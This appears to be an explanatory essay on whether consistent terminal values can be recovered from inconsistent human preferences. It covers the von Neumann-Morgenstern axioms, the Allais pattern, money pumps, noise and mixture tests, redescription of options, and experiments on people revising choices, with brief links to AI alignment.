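# Recovering terminal values from inconsistent preferences: methods, limits and when it is worth trying

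## Inconsistent preferences, terminal values and what it would mean to recover them

People's preferences often conflict. A person may rank one job above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first. Or they may choose the safer gamble from one pair and the riskier gamble from another, though the pairs differ only in an outcome that both gambles in each pair share. Recovering someone's terminal values means finding, behind preferences like these, a consistent set of things the person wants for their own sake. One view is that such a set exists and the conflicts are only apparent. Another is that the preferences people report are the starting point, and no theory can justify correcting them. The dispute arises in decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices, and in behavioural economics, which studies how people actually choose. It also arises in AI alignment,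 the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a system that acts for someone needs some account of what that person wants.

### Preferences and the values behind them

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective and comparative. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, that is a fact about how she evaluates them, not about the merits of tea, and she may not like either much.

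Ann's stated preference is what she says she prefers, and her revealed preference is what her choices, taken at face value, show her ranking higher. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states, but most economists did not follow him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. Recovering terminal values depends on something like their view, because if a preference were only a pattern in behaviour, there would be nothing behind the pattern to recover.

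Some preferences also can't be observed in choices, so an observer has to ask about them. For instance, people have preferences about which lottery prize to win, although nobody gets to choose the prize. The observer can treat an answer as one more piece of behaviour or as the person's report on her own mind, and that report can be wrong.

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and if she stops believing it, she may well drop the preference while caring about her teeth as much as before. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that reason can criticise a preference only if it rests on a false belief or contradicts another preference. The toothpaste case is therefore the easy one for recovery, because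 a new fact removes the conflict without changing the person's ends.

### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected number of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theorist constructs the numbers to fit preferences the agent already has, not to measure pleasure.

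Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, but they don't show whether Bangkok comes close to Cardiff or barely beats Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found that these distances can be measured by offering the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the odds until she likes the lottery exactly as much as the trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, so the numbers can't be used to compare one person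 with another.

How a utility function relates to terminal values depends on how fully the theorist describes the outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A utility function over such outcomes reflects the agent's ends, and the value of toothpaste or a bus ticket follows from the outcomes it makes likely. If the outcomes are sums of money instead, the function mixes ends with means. Even a function over complete outcomes gives only a total for each one, so identifying the values that produced the total takes further work.

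Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function describes an agent's preferences over gambles if those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. Gustafsson gives an everyday example of how people violate each one.

| Axiom | What it requires | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. | Someone can neither rank an apple against an orange nor call them equal. |
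| Transitivity | An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z. | A coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. |
| Continuity | If the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. | Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar. |
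| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third option into two options leaves their ranking as it was. | Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |

The coffee drinker has a reason for each of her preferences. She cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so she chooses less for her health, but she can taste a difference of two, and then she chooses more because she has a sweet tooth. In the independence example, each later gamble gives a one-in-three chance of nothing and otherwise gives the corresponding earlier gamble.

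The theorem shows only that if preferences meet the four axioms, a utility function describes them. It does not establish whether anyone's preferences meet the axioms, or whether anyone ought to obey them. Those who think people ought to obey them need a separate argument, and decision theorists disagree about how well any such argument succeeds. Many deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent holds and does not oblige it to hold one about everything. Most follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any other requirement.

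Larry Temkin and others also doubt that preferences must be transitive. A buyer might compare one pair of cars mainly on speed, another on safety and a third on looks, and they see no reason why her three verdicts should form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If Temkin is right, a cycle of preferences need not contain a mistake, so there may be nothing to repair.

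### The Allais pattern

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but later writers have mostly used dollars.

In Choice 1, option A is $1 million for certain. Option B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In Choice 2, option C is an 11% chance of $1 million and option D is a 10% chance of $5 million, and both otherwise give nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Each option can be pictured as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

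| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the numbers that a utility function gives to winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. For someone who prefers A to B,

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

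Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

For the same person to prefer D to C,

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

So no utility function over these three prizes describes the person's preferences, because 0.11u(1) would have to be both greater and less than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

A utility function can represent a person who is cautious, or to whom a fifth million means less than the first, but neither explains her choices. Suppose u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1. If the extra $4 million matter little to her, u(5) might be 1.05. She then prefers A to B (1 against 0.995), but she also prefers C to D (0.11 against 0.105). If they matter more and u(5) is 1.5, she prefers B to A (1.04 against 1) and D to C (0.15 against 0.11). Both preferences flip at the same point, where u(5) is 1.1.

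The table shows why. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, so under independence they should make no difference. Without that column, both choices are between a million for certain and ten chances in eleven of five million.

### Money pumps

Philosophers who think people ought to obey the axioms often argue from a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences but together are certain to leave it worse off. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955, in which a professor keeps bribing his dean to exchange one job contract for another. In a smaller version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any exchange that gets her the stamp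 she prefers.

She walks into a shop with stamp A. The dealer offers her C for A and 10 cents, and she accepts. He then offers B for C and another 10 cents, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers A for B and another 10 cents, and she accepts that too. She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

The argument works only if the collector ranks combinations of stamps and money, and if some payment is still worth making at every swap, however much she has already spent. It also works only if she doesn't look ahead, because a collector who knows the dealer's plan can refuse the first offer. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats this simple pump, and he constructs others that work on agents who look ahead.

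One of them applies to someone with the Allais pattern. She holds a ticket that becomes option C if a coin lands heads and option B if it lands tails. After the toss she would pay, say, $2 to exchange C for D or B for A. She therefore spends $2 however the coin lands, but an even chance of D or A gives her the same overall odds as an even chance of C or B: 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing. If she foresees this, she will pay $1 before the toss for a version of the original ticket that allows no further trades, even though she could have kept the original for free and declined every offer.

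A resolute agent might escape by deciding in advance to refuse all trades and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson answers that when the later offer comes, she either acts against her current preference, which he counts as irrational, or has changed her preferences, which concedes his point. A reader who thinks that having made a plan can be a good reason to stick to it will reject this answer, and much of the argument depends on whether that reader is right. The argument does not depend on whether such dealers exist or whether people in practice let themselves be pumped for long.

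The more serious limit for recovery is that a pump shows that preferences conflict but not which one to give up. The stamp collector can escape her cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences. If she gives up preferring C to A, her ranking is A, B, C. Giving up A over B leaves B, C, A, and giving up B over C leaves C, A, B. All three rankings are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which is really hers. Similarly, the Allais chooser can become consistent by switching either to B or to C.

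### What recovery can claim

Someone who offers to recover a person's values may be claiming any of three things, each of which requires separate evidence.

The most modest claim is that the inconsistency lies only in how the choices are described. A guest at dinner declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. An observer who records these choices as "nothing over apple" and then "apple over nothing" has written down a contradiction, but the guest's preferences are consistent because she is being polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Correcting the description removes the contradiction without changing her preferences.

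A bolder claim is that the preferences do conflict but a consistent ranking exists underneath. This is a claim about the person's psychology, and it can be false. Someone who has not yet compared two options may already have a settled ranking that reflection would reveal. Someone else might choose either option, with no prior ranking to determine which. A third person, asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, may never find a basis for comparing them. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, so the wording and setting of the question partly determine the answer.

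Utility functions can be a useful model of a person's preferences even if no such ranking exists. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online essay on AI safety, separates the hypothesis that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences from the hypothesis that a given person's values would converge on some utility function with enough time and resources for reflection. Economists' long reliance on the model supports only the first. LessWrong's *Utility Functions*, a reference entry on a discussion site, accepts that the model is useful for people in groups but denies that an individual's drives are coherent or likely to become so. This denial is a summary judgement, not an experimental result.

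The last claim is that the ranking should govern action, whether the person's own or that of someone acting for her. In 1989 the philosopher Richard Arneson gave one account of where this authority might come from. He described a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, if she were calm, fully informed and made no errors in reasoning. These preferences are hard to work out, and if other people try to do it for her, they may end up overruling her while claiming to follow her own preferences.

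Whether a person has a consistent ranking is a separate question from whether that ranking should have authority over her. She might have a settled ranking and disown it, or she might have none and do well to adopt one, though she would then be making her values rather than recovering them. In the discussion under the essay on utility functions, two participants can disagree without settling whether a hidden ranking exists. One argues that little is lost by replacing inconsistent preferences with a utility function, since nobody can fully satisfy them anyway. The other asks in what sense an AI that perfectly imitated a person with absurdly cyclical preferences would be failing that person.

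It is best to check first whether the inconsistency is real, because a badly described option or a misunderstood question would undermine every later step. If the conflict is real, the next step is to show it to the person and ask her about it. She may revise a preference on the spot, which requires less theory from others than any alternative. If she can't answer, or her answers still clash, one can either infer her values from her choices using a model of her mistakes, or find the consistent ranking that departs least from those choices. Either method may leave several candidates. To settle the remaining conflicts, one can consider what she wants to want, or what she would conclude after longer reflection. The last step is to judge whether the resulting ranking has any authority over her and whether it is worth the effort.

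## Checking whether the inconsistency is real

Someone's recorded choices may seem contradictory even if her preferences are consistent. She may have chosen in different moods, misunderstood a question, or cared about some feature of the options that the observer didn't record.

### Changing moods

Suppose a woman often chooses between two of three options, x, y and z, and has three moods that are equally common. In one mood she ranks x over y over z, in another y over z over x, and in the third z over x over y. An observer who pools her choices over a few months will find that she picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each about two-thirds of the time.

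| Pair | Mood x, y, z | Mood y, z, x | Mood z, x, y | Pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | y | x | x two thirds of the time |
| y or z | y | y | z | y two thirds of the time |
| z or x | x | z | z | z two thirds of the time |

She prefers x to y in most of her moods, y to z in most, and z to x in most, which is the same cycle as the stamp collector's. But her preferences within each mood are transitive, so she never holds cyclical preferences. A dealer could still make money from her by waiting for her mood to change between trades, though he would be exploiting her changes of mind rather than a contradiction in her preferences.

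Researchers often test for transitivity with a majority rule called weak stochastic transitivity. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* applies this rule to monkeys choosing between rewards. A monkey that picks A over B in more than half of trials, and B over C in more than half, should also pick A over C in more than half. The woman breaks this rule, so breaking it does not prove that anyone's preferences were intransitive at any moment.

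The triangle inequality is a better test for a mixture of moods. Write P(xy) for the share of choices between x and y in which she picks x. If all her moods are transitive, then for any three options

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

This is because in any mood where she ranks x over y and y over z, she also ranks x over z. So P(xz) is at least the share of time she spends in such moods. That share is at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, just as two things that happen on 70% and 60% of days must happen together on at least 30% of days.

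In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the woman only just meets the condition. If she had followed the cycle 80% of the time, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of transitive moods could explain her choices. According to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, choices among up to five options that meet every inequality of this kind always fit some mixture of transitive rankings. In that study, people chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes chose unstably, but their choices still fitted the mixture model.

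Passing the test proves less than failing it. A man who has a real cyclical preference but mistakenly chooses against it a third of the time would produce the same pooled results as the woman with three moods. The observer can tell them apart by asking about all three pairs in one sitting. The woman's answers will never form a cycle within a sitting, but the man's will about a third of the time if his mistakes are independent.

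The best-known evidence of intransitive preferences comes from an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance of winning between the two extremes. He picked eight students whose answers in a preliminary session leaned this way, and each chose 20 times from every pair. Several of them mostly chose as he expected, so their majority choices were intransitive.

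Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reexamined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and data from more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice in people and animals. They objected that those studies had mostly used criteria, such as the majority rule, that a person can fail even if their preferences change but are always transitive. When they tested for mixtures of transitive rankings instead, many of the studies' data fit. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter raised a similar objection to *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study that had sorted people by an index of intransitivity. The index wasn't based on a model of how a person's choices vary, so they reclassified the participants using both the mixture model and the majority rule.

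Given these reanalyses, an observer needs more evidence than a majority cycle before he concludes that someone's preferences conflict. Some people may still have cyclical preferences, and Tversky's explanation of how a cycle could arise is still plausible. If a person's moods explain her majority cycle, the observer has no mistake to correct, but he still has to decide which mood to follow when he acts for her.

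### Pooling several people

Three people who each hold a different one of the woman's three rankings would produce the same table. Pooled percentages alone therefore can't show whether different people choose differently or one person chooses differently on different occasions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) separate these two sources of variation in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

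Developers training language models often pool many annotators' judgements about which of two answers is better. If some annotators care most about accuracy, others about brevity and others about tone, the pooled judgements can form a cycle even though every annotator is consistent. If developers record who made each judgement, they can check whether any individual annotator is inconsistent. Without that record, they may treat disagreement between annotators as an error to average away.

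### Noise in choices between gambles

Noise can also make someone appear to violate independence. In a 1979 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky offered people 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain sum. They also offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% took the chance of 4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires choosing the same prize in both. Economists call this reversal the common-ratio effect.

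Someone whose values satisfy independence can still show the common-ratio effect. Suppose a woman's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for 3,000 and 1.15 for 4,000. The certain 3,000 beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.08 (1 against 0.92), and the 25% chance of 3,000 beats the 20% chance of 4,000 by 0.02 (0.25 against 0.23). Suppose also that each time she compares two options, the difference is shifted by a random error, equally likely to be anywhere from -0.1 to 0.1. She will take the certain 3,000 90% of the time but the 25% chance of 3,000 only 60% of the time. An observer who sees her choose once from each pair has a 36% chance of seeing her take the certain 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000, which is the common-ratio effect, and a 6% chance of seeing the opposite reversal.

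To get round this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 900 people online to value gambles instead of choosing between them (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). With the numbers above, a participant would name the certain sum that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. She would then name the sum that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Independence requires the two sums to be equal. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference that would produce the common-ratio effect. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could generate the effect in people who had no common-ratio preference.

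Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise distorts valuations too. They show that, under common assumptions about errors, comparing average valuations gives a biased result unless people are exactly risk-neutral. They propose a stricter test of choices, which counts a reversal only if the certain sum is chosen more than half the time in one pair and the riskier gamble is chosen more than half the time in the other. The noisy woman above counts as consistent under this test because, despite her errors, she still chooses her preferred option at least half the time.

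They applied this test to 143 experimental designs from a survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* Blavatskyy and colleagues had counted the common-ratio effect in 59.4% of the designs and the opposite reversal in 10.5%. Under this test, the shares were 41% and 7%. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, each pattern appeared in 10% of designs.

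Part of the disagreement comes from the gambles experimenters choose. Earlier studies mostly paired a guaranteed sum with a gamble of similar average payout, the pairing most likely to produce a reversal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated someone who misweights probabilities in the way many behavioural economists think people do, and he reversed his choice in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. So a real conflict of this kind may occur only in close decisions, and an observer who finds one should not assume it affects the person's other choices.

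Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, suggest another way to separate noise from preference: designing the pairs so that the differences in expected utility are equal. They keep the choice between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. In the other pair, the alternative to a certain 3 is no longer an 80% chance of 4, but a gamble with a 20% chance of 4, a 75% chance of 3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Whatever utilities the prizes have, the gap between the options is now the same in both pairs, so the same kind of error affects both equally. If people still choose the riskier option much more often in one pair, that kind of error can't be the reason.

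Allais's original gambles already have this property, because the options in each of his choices differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and differ there in the same way. Noise is therefore a weaker explanation of the Allais pattern than of the common-ratio effect. But an earlier review by Blavatskyy and colleagues of 81 designs based on Allais's gambles found the standard pattern in only 38, no pattern in 27 and the reverse in 16. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) mapped both kinds of violation over a wider range of gambles and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility explains. So noise does not seem to explain all of the inconsistency, but economists don't yet agree on what the rest looks like.

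### Misreading and complexity

A person may also give a steady answer to a question she has misunderstood or found too hard. People tend to value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and they do the opposite with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern and usually treat it as an attitude to risk. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory attributes it to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

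Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern appears even without risk. He showed participants 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain in this example. Participants valued each version by going down a list of increasing sums and marking the point where they would rather take the sum.

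Nobody has a reason to value that mirror at anything other than $22.50. Yet on average participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists have read as a preference about risk is a mistake people make when an option is hard to value. If he is right, someone who recovers values from choices between gambles should correct for these patterns rather than treat them as part of what the person wants.

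In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a critical reanalysis of Oprea's data. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In addition, 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

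Simonsohn adds that careless answers on a price list can look like the fourfold pattern. A 10% chance of $25 has an average payout of $2.50, and most sums on the list are higher, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it. A 90% chance of $25 has an average payout of $22.50, and most sums are lower, so the same person will usually undervalue it.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answers that the questions were meant to train participants, whose errors fell sharply as they received corrections. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct figure in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three quarters of the individual incorrect valuations. The correlation between valuations of mirrors and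 lotteries also held. In a revised abstract that Wu (2025) circulated in July, the critics attribute this correlation to noise as well. In a shorter response to the blog, Oprea says he is not rejecting prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour.

The mean and the median are both correct here, because most of the participants who understood the task valued mirrors properly, while a minority made errors that were mostly in one direction. The direction of the errors does not settle the dispute, since random answers on a price list produce errors in the same direction. Direct choices between two options avoid that problem, but experiments using them have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Simonsohn cites one by Wu in which people treated them quite differently. Oprea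 has shown that some people produce these patterns even when no risk is involved, but not that most people's attitudes to risk are mistakes.

An observer can still use the method on one person while the dispute continues. He asks her to value both a gamble and its riskless version, and checks that she understands each. If she says that 10% of $25, paid for certain, is worth $6, her valuation of a 10% chance of $25 is little evidence of her attitude to risk. If she values the certain version at $2.50 but would still pay $6 for the gamble, she may well like long shots.

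### Choices that cannot conflict

An observer can also make the opposite error and take someone for consistent because her choices could not have conflicted. Lim and Strzalecki show how easily this happens. A researcher who records only the two choices of the Allais pattern and checks them against the four axioms one at a time will find no violation, because independence links each choice to others that he never observed. To find the violation, he has to work out what the axioms together imply about those missing choices.

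A direct test avoids this problem. For each choice, the test subtracts the rejected option's probability of each prize from the chosen option's. The choices are inconsistent with expected utility exactly when some weighted sum of these differences is zero for every prize, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. In the Allais pattern, choosing A over B changes the chances of nothing, $1 million and $5 million by −1, +11 and −10 percentage points. Choosing D over C changes them by +1, −11 and +10. The two sets of changes add up to zero, so no utility function fits both choices.

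Cancelling is possible only if the same prizes appear repeatedly. Some experimenters draw prizes at random from a continuous range to avoid being accused of picking questions that trap people. Lim and Strzalecki prove that the data from such an experiment will fit expected utility with probability one, whatever the participants choose, because each gamble has its own prizes. In practice experimenters round the prizes, but the result hardly changes. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between gambles, 4,741 people answered at least two questions, and none could have violated expected utility, whatever they chose. The data do provide some evidence against a stricter theory in which people also prefer more money to less. Of these people, 2,035 could have violated it, and 414 did.

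Finding no contradictions means little unless the observer also reports how many were possible. This also applies to learning a person's values from her everyday choices, which seldom repeat the same outcomes in combinations that could reveal a contradiction.

### Redescribing the options

Sometimes the observer has recorded the choices accurately but described the options too coarsely. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who would take an apple if there were several but declines the last one. He uses it to argue against a standard condition on choice, that someone who picks an option from a larger menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest violates this condition only if taking the last apple and taking one of several are described as the same option.

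In a different kind of example from Sen, someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but decline if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but she has learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Neither she nor the earlier guest has a conflict to repair, but the observer needs to record what she believed when she chose and describe the guest's act more fully.

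Redescription is risky because it can excuse any choice. If the observer describes each of the stamp collector's stamps by what she gave up for it, she has chosen "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A". Each description occurs in only one of her choices, so her choices cannot conflict.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome answers that an observer may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The collector has no reason to care which stamp she turned down, so her preferences are still cyclic. The guest's choices are consistent because she has a reason to care about being greedy.

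Broome tests the rule on a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Maurice could say that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Broome's rule allows this if cowardice is a reason to care about the difference. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, Rome above climbing, and climbing above staying at home as a coward, so he must also prefer the first way of staying at home to the second. Nobody could ever offer him a choice between those two, so the observer has to ask him whether he has that preference.

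The rule prevents empty excuses, but it requires the observer to judge what is worth caring about before finding out what the person values. Suppose a woman dislikes taking the last of anything, even when she is alone in her own kitchen. Politeness gives her no reason to mind, so an observer who finds her dislike irrational must call her choices inconsistent. A follower of Hume would call it an unusual taste and leave it alone. The second answer is better for learning what she values, because she does care whether she takes the last one and would notice if someone acting for her ignored that.

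Broome's rule can also be too generous, because a difference that a person could reasonably care about may have played no part in her choice. A guest might decline the last apple because it is bruised, and her host might assume she is being polite. So the observer should look for evidence that the difference matters to her, apart from the choices he wants to explain. He could start by checking whether she also leaves the last biscuit at other people's houses.

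The same standard applies to a common defence of the Allais pattern. The chooser says that winning nothing from option B would be worse than winning nothing from D, because B made a prize almost certain and she would be bitterly disappointed. Let d be the utility she loses through that disappointment, and set u(0) at 0 and u(1) at 1. If winning nothing from C or D brings no such disappointment, she prefers D to C when u(5) is above 1.1, as before. She prefers A to B when

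0.11 > 0.10u(5) − 0.01d

which means that d must be greater than 10u(5) − 11.

If u(5) is 1.15, d has to be more than 0.5, so the disappointment must lower her utility by more than half of what winning $1 million would add. If u(5) is 1.5, it must lower her utility by more than four times what the million would add. The first figure is conceivable, but the second is hard to believe of anyone. Even if it is rational to care about disappointment, it explains her choices only if she would feel enough of it.

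The observer can't measure d with the usual lotteries, because no lottery can guarantee her the disappointment of losing a prize she was almost certain to win. But he can ask her to choose for a nephew who will never learn that there was a gamble, and tell her that she won't hear the result either. If she now chooses B and D, or A and C, disappointment was probably part of what she cared about, though she may instead be bolder or more cautious with someone else's money. If she still chooses A and D, disappointment can't be the reason, and unless she can point to another difference between the outcomes, her preferences violate independence.

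## Showing people the conflict and letting them revise

If a conflict remains after these checks, the observer can show it to the person and see whether she changes her mind. Her response is hard to interpret, because people change their answers for many reasons besides finding a mistake.

### Savage's change of mind

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put his two choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, who preferred A to B and D to C. These preferences violated the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Savage's own theory that is closely related to independence. Under that principle, an event in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them.

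In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explained how he had reconsidered. He restated the prizes as $500,000 and $2.5 million and rearranged the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, as in the earlier table of the Allais pattern. With tickets 12 to 100 set aside, both choices depended on whether he preferred $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had corrected an error, though he granted that in one important sense a preference can't be wrong.

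The table resolved the conflict for Savage because he had a firm answer to that one question. A bolder person could accept his reasoning and switch from A to B instead. Someone who agrees with Allais could also object to the table itself. She likes A because it is certain, which is obvious from the first description but easy to miss once the prizes are spread over three columns of tickets.

### Arguments for and against the axiom

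In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people choices like Allais's, showed each of them an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Violating Savage's axiom was still the most common response. But the group was small, and nobody stood to win any money.

In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse published a rerun of the experiment with 147 people and real payments. They laid out the gambles by ticket number from the start, so participants could see that tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option they took. Even so, 60 people broke the axiom. Those 60 then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and the other 87 read Allais's argument for breaking it.

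After the arguments, 32 of the 60 people who had broken the axiom switched to obeying it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it. The number of violations therefore hardly changed, going from 60 to 61. The first figure alone would suggest that about half of the original violations were mistakes, but the switches in the other direction make that harder to conclude. At first the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, for which nobody has offered much of a justification. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 were the Allais pattern.

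Giving way to an argument is weak evidence that someone had made a mistake, because she might have given way to the opposite argument too. The observer could show her both. In a separate experiment, Kruse compared people who read both arguments with people who read only the one against their choices, and found that the two groups switched about equally often. This suggests that people weren't simply obeying the only advice they got, though it doesn't show that those who switched had held their new preference all along.

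### Choosing an axiom and then breaking it

In those experiments, the experimenter argued for the axiom. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) looked for support for it from the participants instead. They first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow.

The rules included transitivity, independence and the menu rule, which is the condition on larger and smaller menus that Sen's dinner guest broke. Dominance requires choosing one gamble over another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum. Consistency requires making the same choice whenever the same pair comes up. Branch independence requires that, when two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with the same new outcome in both leaves the choice unchanged. The Allais pattern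 breaks this rule, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. If a participant selected transitivity and later chose gamble X over Y and Y over Z, the computer could choose X over Z for her and pay her whatever X produced. If she hadn't selected the rule, she would choose between X and Z herself.

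Next, each participant made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked from earlier experiments to provoke as many violations as possible. They then showed each participant every case in which she had broken a rule she had selected. For example, someone who had selected the menu rule might have taken a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but taken the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 gamble wasn't on offer. She could drop the rule, change either choice or leave everything as it was, and any of her original or revised answers could determine her pay. Being able to revise either the rule or the choices is a small-scale version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

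| Axiom | People who selected it | Of those, people who broke it | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu rule | 83% | 38% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
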